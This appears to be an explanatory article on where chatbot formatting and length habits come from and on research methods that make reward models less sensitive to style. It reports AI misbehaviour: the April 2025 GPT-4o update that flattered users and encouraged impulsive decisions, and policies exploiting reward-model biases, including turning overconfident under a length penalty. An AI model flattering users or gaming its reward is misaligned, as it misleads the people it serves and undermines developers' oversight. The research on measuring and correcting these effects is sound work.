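Fifteen of the models came from five families with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, differences in whether models used lists fell by 40%, but the typical difference in length between two models' answers grew by 32%. Differences in header use didn't change reliably. These figures measure how much models differ from one another, so they don't show whether lists became more or less common.

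The five developers' models grew further apart in length, even though length has the clearest association with winning. If all five developers had been trying to win arena votes, we would expect their models to converge on length. Some may have tried harder than others, but shared training data would explain the models' growing agreement on lists at least as well as the pursuit of votes would.

Freeburg found much less formatting in some newer models. In the essay test, GPT-4.1 used 6.3 formatting elements per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 used none, while Claude Sonnet 4 used 6.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 1.0. Each figure comes from only ten essays, and Sonnet and Opus are separate lines of models, so this is only a rough sign of change between generations. Most people would also want little formatting in an essay.

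The timing is consistent with arena rankings having influenced formatting. Once the style-adjusted ranking became Chatbot Arena's default view, apparently in May 2025, extra length and Markdown should have helped a model's visible rank less, and developers may have cut back in response. They may equally have been responding to users tired of bullet points, and shorter answers also cost less to generate.

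### What developers have disclosed

Companies' dealings with the arena are partly on record, including their tests of unreleased models. Companies also quote their arena rankings in launch announcements, and Caoui infers from this that they watch what voters like and respond to it. This is plausible because a company that advertises a score has a reason to raise it. But none of this evidence shows which features of an assistant changed as a result.

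OpenAI has described its use of feedback from ChatGPT's own users in more detail. In August 2024, it updated GPT-4o after experiments and comments showed that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers had changed, but was still working out how to measure and describe such changes.

This kind of selection can give a product a new style that nobody intended, but here the preferences were those of ChatGPT users. OpenAI also credited user feedback for changes to the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. According to Freeburg, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT used em dashes because of user preference.

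According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT has a billion users a week. Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard has collected 9.2 million votes in total. A company of OpenAI's size can therefore learn what people like without an arena, although an arena is still useful for comparing its models with competitors'.

### Other places the habits could come from

Example answers used in training are a strong candidate for the source of assistants' formatting. According to a passage Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning on "ideal responses written by humans". If the people who write these examples like tidy headings, the model will learn to write them before anyone compares two answers.

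Models can also acquire traits from other models' answers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning but only 59.8% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. In a second test, they trained two copies of one base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. The classifier distinguished the copies 98.9% of the time, so each had kept traits of the model whose answers it was trained on.

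These tests used the full text, so they don't show how much of the copied style was formatting. But copying makes it harder to trace any habit to its source. If one company tunes a model for arena votes and others train on its answers, the other companies' models could inherit its bullet points even if those companies never looked at a vote. The same would happen if the first model's bullet points came from a style guide instead.

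LLM judges could have the same effect as voters, or a stronger one. They may explain the spread of emoji better than voters do, since GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred emoji in Zhang and colleagues' test. But a developer can also decide to make a model use more emoji. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had become "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage."

Developers write down at least some of their decisions about style. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, has a section on appropriate style. In September 2025, OpenAI expanded that section's principles and examples for the default personality. The company can also change an assistant without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. OpenAI labelled its January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality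 a system prompt update. Users can adjust warmth and emoji in the settings.

Such instructions can be very effective. Ten of the twelve models Freeburg tested used some Markdown in their essays. When told to write in prose without it, nine of the ten stopped using it, and the tenth, Claude Haiku 3.5, fell from 5.4 elements per 1,000 words to 0.9. One sentence in a system prompt could therefore hide formatting habits a model had learned from votes, or add formatting to a model that had learned none. Anyone who measures an assistant only through its app can't tell which has happened.

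### When user feedback made ChatGPT flattering

The best-documented case of popular feedback changing a deployed assistant involves flattery rather than formatting. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more eager to please. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

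OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also cites too much attention to short-term feedback as a cause of the sycophancy.

A thumbs-up resembles an arena vote in that both are quick reactions, often given before people can find out whether the advice was any good. But someone who clicks a thumb is rating one answer from an assistant they chose, whereas an arena voter compares answers from two anonymous models. The case shows that a large company has used thumbs ratings as a reward and released the result to the public. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and several things changed in the same update, so the exact contribution of the ratings is unknown.

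### Plainer answers by choice

OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's style several times in 2025 and 2026, mostly towards less formatting.

| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | More emoji |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | Slightly more concise, with fewer emoji and less layered Markdown |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Shorter answers, less formatting, fewer emoji |
| Late May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer answers that are too long or full of bullets |
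| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tighter formatting and less unnecessary detail |

OpenAI said in its release announcement for GPT-5.5 Instant that it was reducing "verbosity and overformatting". eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reported that the model used about 30% fewer words and 29% fewer lines.

In an example from the August announcement, someone asks whether they can cycle across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant's reply is about 175 words long, with separate bullet points for rain, wind and temperature, and includes a warning about the surf. GPT-5.6 Sol's reply is about 70 words long, has no bullet points, and forecasts dry but windy weather. OpenAI considers this the stronger answer because it addresses the question first and keeps only the details a cyclist needs. However, OpenAI chose the example itself, and it had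 also promised brevity when it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

Arena voters tend to choose longer answers, so they might well have disagreed with OpenAI's decision to make ChatGPT's answers plainer. If OpenAI had cared only about raw votes, it would have had little reason to make that change.

These releases show that a developer can choose a style for an assistant that goes against the average voter's taste, but not where the earlier style came from. The word "overformatting" suggests that OpenAI had come to see the amount of formatting as a fault. Training on preferences could have produced that fault without anyone intending it, but so could training on example answers or using an LLM judge that gave higher scores to answers with bullet points.

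### What would tie a habit to arena votes?

To establish that an assistant bolds the first words of every bullet point because of arena votes, we would need records showing that its developer trained it on votes, used a reward model fitted to them, or chose between versions by arena score. We would also need answers to the same prompts from before and after that step, with the same system prompt. A comparison model would have to go through the same step without the votes, since extra training alone can change a model's style. The habit would also have to be present in the version people use.

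No published case appears to meet all of these conditions. It is unclear how Meta made the arena version of Llama 4 Maverick, the RSI Arena experiment had no comparison group without votes, and the feedback that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery came from ChatGPT's own users.

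## Can training be made less sensitive to style?

Developers can try to reduce the influence of style by changing the preference data, the reward model or the policy's training objective, or by correcting a reward model after it has been trained. In experiments, these methods have made reward models choose long or formatted answers less often, or made policies write shorter answers. It is less clear that the resulting models are better, because a policy that can no longer earn reward through length may earn it in another way, such as by sounding overconfident.

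Style control of a ranking doesn't make training less sensitive to style, because it leaves the votes unchanged. A reward model trained on those votes can still learn that long answers win.

### Deleting formatted answers

The simplest approach is to delete every training pair in which an answer contains the unwanted formatting. Zhang and colleagues did this with bold text and lists in UltraFeedback. Their reward model then chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 49% of the time instead of 89%, and the version with a list 52.5% of the time instead of 92.5%.

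But deletion removed 57% of the training pairs, mainly because lists are so common. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in all four categories. Zhang and colleagues had already removed the test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, so the drop wasn't merely due to the model ignoring formatting. The model had less data to learn from, and that data was probably missing many of the questions that call for a structured answer.

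Adding data can also have unwanted effects. OffsetBias is the reward model FsfairX after further training on examples meant to counter several other biases. In Zhang and colleagues' test, FsfairX chose bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5% of the time. OffsetBias chose bold text less often (77.5%) but lists more often (84%).

### Separate scores for quality and style

A developer can keep all the data and give the reward model a separate place to put its preference for style. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, designed a reward model that gives each answer two scores, q for quality and s for length. Both come from the same network and differ only in the last layer. The sum of the two has to explain which answer people preferred:

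ranking loss = −ln sigmoid((q + s for the preferred answer) − (q + s for the rejected answer))

A second loss pushes the scores apart:

length loss = |correlation of q with length| − correlation of s with length

The length loss is lowest, at −1, when q has no correlation with length and s follows length perfectly. If annotators picked some answers partly because they were longer, s can account for the effect of length, so q doesn't have to. Another term keeps the weights behind the two scores perpendicular. Chen and colleagues also normalise the weights to prevent a model from satisfying the length loss by giving every answer the same q. After training, they discard s and train the policy on q alone.

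They tested the design on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset that volunteers wrote and rated. The correlation between reward and length fell almost to zero, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The results look less complete if you separate the pairs by which answer was longer.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
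|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality score only | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the quality score still got more than half the pairs wrong. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model picks the longer answer about 78% of the time and the quality score about 73%, both more often than people do. The quality score can still favor longer answers because the length loss uses a correlation across answers to many different prompts, whereas each test pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

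But the policies trained on the quality score did improve. Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had about the same average length, so that a judge's preference for length couldn't decide the result. GPT-4 scored those trained on the quality score higher at nearly every length, and eight college students also preferred them.

### The same design for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-score design to formatting by replacing length with a count of bold words or list items. They call the quality score A and the formatting score D.

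Correlation with the reward is harder to measure for bold text than for length, because only a few percent of UltraFeedback answers contain bold text. Training uses small batches of data. If no answer in a batch has bold text, the correlation is undefined, and if only one or two do, it is mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the formatting, and skipped the correlation loss for those without it.

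The table shows how often each reward model chose the formatted version of an answer, and its accuracy in the four categories of RewardBench.

| Training | Chose bold | Chose lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores for bold, not grouped | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
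| Two scores for bold, grouped | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Two scores for lists, grouped | – | 54.0% | 98.4% | 72.9% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Two scores for both, grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Without grouping, the reward model was worse than the one trained on less than half the data, but grouping made it about as accurate as the original.

Zhang and colleagues write that they kept score D for this evaluation, but this is almost certainly a slip. The training loss pushes D to follow the amount of formatting as closely as possible, so D should choose bold nearly every time. The reward model chose it only 54.5% of the time, so it must have been using A, the score from which the loss removes formatting.

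A target of 50% may not be right, because people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment chose the version with a list nearly 90% of the time. If that result applies to Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the correction moved the reward model away from what people like. A developer might still want the correction, since even an accurate preference can grow during training, but its purpose would then be to limit that growth rather than to fix a mistake in the reward model.

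Zhang and colleagues used a corrected reward model to re-rank eight existing chatbots, and most of the Llama models fell while Claude and GPT-4 rose. Their results show that a reward model can be made nearly insensitive to bold text, but they don't report training a policy with the corrected model, so we don't know whether such a policy would use less bold text.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to redesign, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the training objective. They started from the usual RLHF objective and subtracted a charge of α for every token in an answer. Working through the same algebra that leads to ordinary DPO then gives:

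loss = −ln sigmoid(m_w − m_l + α × (length of winner − length of loser))

Here m is β × ln(new probability / reference probability), w stands for the winning answer, and l for the losing one. When α is zero, this is ordinary DPO.

The extra term makes the policy learn more from pairs in which the winning answer is shorter. Suppose α is 0.01 and the winning answer is 100 tokens longer than the loser. The term adds 1 to the sum inside the sigmoid, which lowers the loss and reduces the pair's effect on the policy. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 1 and the pair has more effect. At the start of training, when m is zero for both answers, the second pair has about 2.7 times as much effect as the first.

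Park and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. But ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average. Adding the length term kept answers much closer to the starting model's length.

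GPT-4's overall judgement of the answers hardly changed, which is encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Among policies whose answers had similar average lengths, those trained with the length term won up to 20% more often on the conversations and about 15% more often on the summaries. Raising β also kept answers short, but it holds the whole policy near its starting point, whereas the length term allowed the policy to change a good deal in other respects.

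*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces part of the problem to DPO itself, which is sensitive to answer length during training. A modified version reduced output length by 10–40% while improving performance, especially in reasoning.

Park and colleagues point out that their derivation also holds for other penalties. A developer could penalize each bold phrase instead of each token. But a fixed penalty applies to useful and useless formatting alike, so the developer would have to decide how much bold text is too much.

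### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and many developers use one that somebody else trained. Shinoda and colleagues therefore developed a correction that works while the reward model scores answers. As described earlier, it holds the neurons whose activity tracks five style features at their median values.

Shinoda and colleagues compared it with two simpler corrections. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. The other, a calibration method, estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. In the table of results for FsfairX, the first two columns of figures give its accuracy on RM-Bench. The rest give AlpacaEval results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO training on answers labelled by each version of FsfairX.

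| Correction | Better answer is more stylish | Better answer is plainer | Length after DPO (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 2,368 | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 1,881 | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Length calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 1,929 | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| Neurons at median | 89.0% | 49.0% | 2,345 | 39.5% | 51.2% |

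Length calibration raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 30 points but lowered it on the easy pairs by 29. It seems to have replaced a preference for stylish answers with a preference for plain ones. Testing only on the hard pairs would have made it look like a large improvement.

Altering the neurons avoided this trade-off but left the policy's answers about as long as before. Length also barely changed with a second reward model, going from 2,193 to 2,201 characters. Both win rates rose slightly, so the labels may have improved in some way.

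*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights, w, in the reward model's last layer. The earlier layers turn an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and the last layer multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results.

It first learns to recognise seven attributes in h: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. To do this, Liu and colleagues train a kind of sparse autoencoder on natural differences between answers and, for most attributes, on answers rewritten to have more or less of the attribute. They then find the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and remove some of that direction from the weights:

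new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

At λ = 1, the reward no longer rises or falls with the attribute, at least on the data used to find C. A smaller λ leaves some of the preference in place, and a larger one reverses it. For each attribute, BiasReducer picks the λ that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two points.

For each new dataset, BiasReducer examines the answers and their scores, but not which answers people preferred, and applies up to four of the edits that seem most relevant to the reward model. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench pairs in which the better answer is plainer, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, another test of superficial preferences.

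### A test built from arena votes

Liu and colleagues also made a test called Arena-StyleConflict from Chatbot Arena's 140K release. They took English single-message battles that weren't about code and had a clear winner, then kept those in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much Markdown. They sampled 1,000 of these pairs.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the voter. The middle column covers a version that Liu and colleagues trained further on augmented preference data, another way to reduce bias.

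| Reward model | Unedited | Trained further | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 27.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 40.3% | 43.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 48.9% | 69.6% |
| Average | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

An unedited score of 20% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, but the test includes only pairs in which a voter chose the shorter, less formatted answer. A program that always picked the shorter answer would therefore score 100%, regardless of content.

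The selection can penalise even a perfect model of the voters. Suppose that in each of 1,000 battles, 60% of people would prefer the longer answer. The best prediction is then the longer answer every time, but about 400 votes will still go to the shorter one. The test keeps only those 400 votes, so the best predictor gets all of them wrong.

The scores therefore can't show how biased the unedited reward models are, or how much of the improvement comes from better judgement. For Qwen3-1.7B, BiasReducer's single-edit version selected length as the feature to edit. An edit with λ = 1, which removes the association between reward and length, raised the score by 4 points. The selected edit had a λ of at least 1.5 and raised the score by 16.35 points, so about three quarters of the gain came from penalising length. This doesn't explain all the results, because on two of the other models the selected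 edit raised the score by less than λ = 1 would have.

A fairer test would add the battles in which voters chose the longer, more formatted answer, and report a separate score for each set. A reward model that had gotten better at judging content should improve on the original pairs without losing much on the added ones. A model that had only learned to penalize length would gain on one set and lose on the other, as FsfairX did after length calibration.

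### When one bias replaces another

Even a good score on both sets wouldn't show how a trained policy would behave. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one superficial preference from a reward can make the policy exploit another.

They demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an openly available reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. For each token in an answer, they subtracted a penalty from the reward. They ran the training four times each with no penalty, a medium penalty and a strong penalty.

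| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the decline.

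A length penalty probably discourages hedging because hedges add words. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" is longer than "1912", so a policy that loses reward for every word has a reason to drop the hedge. Reward models already tend to give confident answers higher scores.

This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and the experiment doesn't establish that one caused the other. The penalty may have damaged accuracy more directly, by favouring answers that omit useful facts or reasoning. In either case, the policy got worse even though its answer length improved as intended. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

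Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, perhaps because disagreeing politely takes more words. A length penalty could therefore make models more sycophantic, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

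### Why fixed pairs can't reveal the problem

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers, but a policy generates its own during training. The remaining preferences that the policy exploits in the reward model depend on what it can write and tends to write.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.4 extra for a long, careful answer, 0.3 for a short answer that states a guess as fact, and nothing for a short, careful one. An edit then removes only the reward for length. The table shows the results of the KL formula, with β = 0.1, for a policy that sometimes writes each kind of answer.

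| Kind of answer | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 40% | 83% | 8% |
| Short, confident guess | 20% | 15% | 83% |
| Short and careful | 40% | 2% | 8% |

The edit removed the preference for length, but the reward for length had been limiting confident guesses, which now make up most of the policy's answers.

A second policy never states guesses as fact and starts with equal shares of long and short careful answers. Training it on the original reward makes 98% of its answers long, while training it on the edited reward leaves the shares equal, as the developer hoped. The reward model, the edit and the score on any fixed set of answers are the same for both policies, so the developer cannot use such a score to predict which result training will produce.

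Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. Depending on the case, training on the corrected reward produces a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a new bias in place of the old one, or a worse policy. No test on the fixed answers can distinguish the four cases, even if the testers know the true quality of each answer.

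Despite the proof, accuracy on fixed pairs helps predict how training will go, though it can't guarantee that a particular correction is safe. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO.

A correction can also look better than it is if it shrinks every reward. Tests that count correct choices miss this because they ignore the size of the rewards. Smaller rewards, like a higher β, make the policy learn less, and its answers might become shorter for that reason alone.

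Averages over many prompts can also mislead. Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models with the same kind of length calibration that Shinoda and colleagues used. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those the new preference was stronger than the old one. Best-of-n and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so this is the preference a policy would respond to.

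### What a convincing test would measure

Researchers can check a corrected reward by looking at what the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training the same starting policy with the original and the corrected reward, or at least using each reward to select that policy's answers with best-of-n. Researchers should then compare the quality of the answers and several traits besides the one they meant to change, including length, confidence, sycophancy and formatting. They should repeat this with at least two different starting policies and check that the correction hasn't changed the spread of the rewards.

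None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to rule out that its method replaced one bias with another. Twelve found that trained or selected answers improved, but didn't track the answers' other traits. Five found that quality fell in at least one setting, and one of these tested a method that Lamparth helped develop. The rest didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in a trained policy's answers.

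The 30 methods may still work, even though their developers haven't collected the evidence to show it. The recommended test also covers only the traits someone thought to measure, so even a perfect result wouldn't rule out changes in others, such as humour or political tone.

BiasReducer is more recent than this survey and comes closer to the standard than most. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies on Chatbot Arena prompts, one with the original Mistral-7B reward model and one with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

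| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward and by 11 with the edited reward, which also led to slightly higher quality. Llama's answers got shorter with no real change in quality. The two models come from different developers, and neither became more sycophantic. With 100 prompts, though, the difference in Qwen's sycophancy amounts to four answers.

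Confidence was the trait that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues asked the judge whether each answer expressed unsupported confidence, but their tables leave out the judgments. The quality score offers some reassurance, because they told the judge to consider whether an answer was appropriately certain. But a single score can hide a rise in false confidence if the answers improved in other ways. They also ran no test with known right answers, such as TriviaQA, where the damage from the length penalty was clearest.

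The results don't include counts of bold text or lists either, so they can't show whether BiasReducer's formatting edit makes a trained policy format less. Liu and colleagues already have the answers and the judge's ratings, so they could count the Markdown and publish the confidence ratings without retraining anything.
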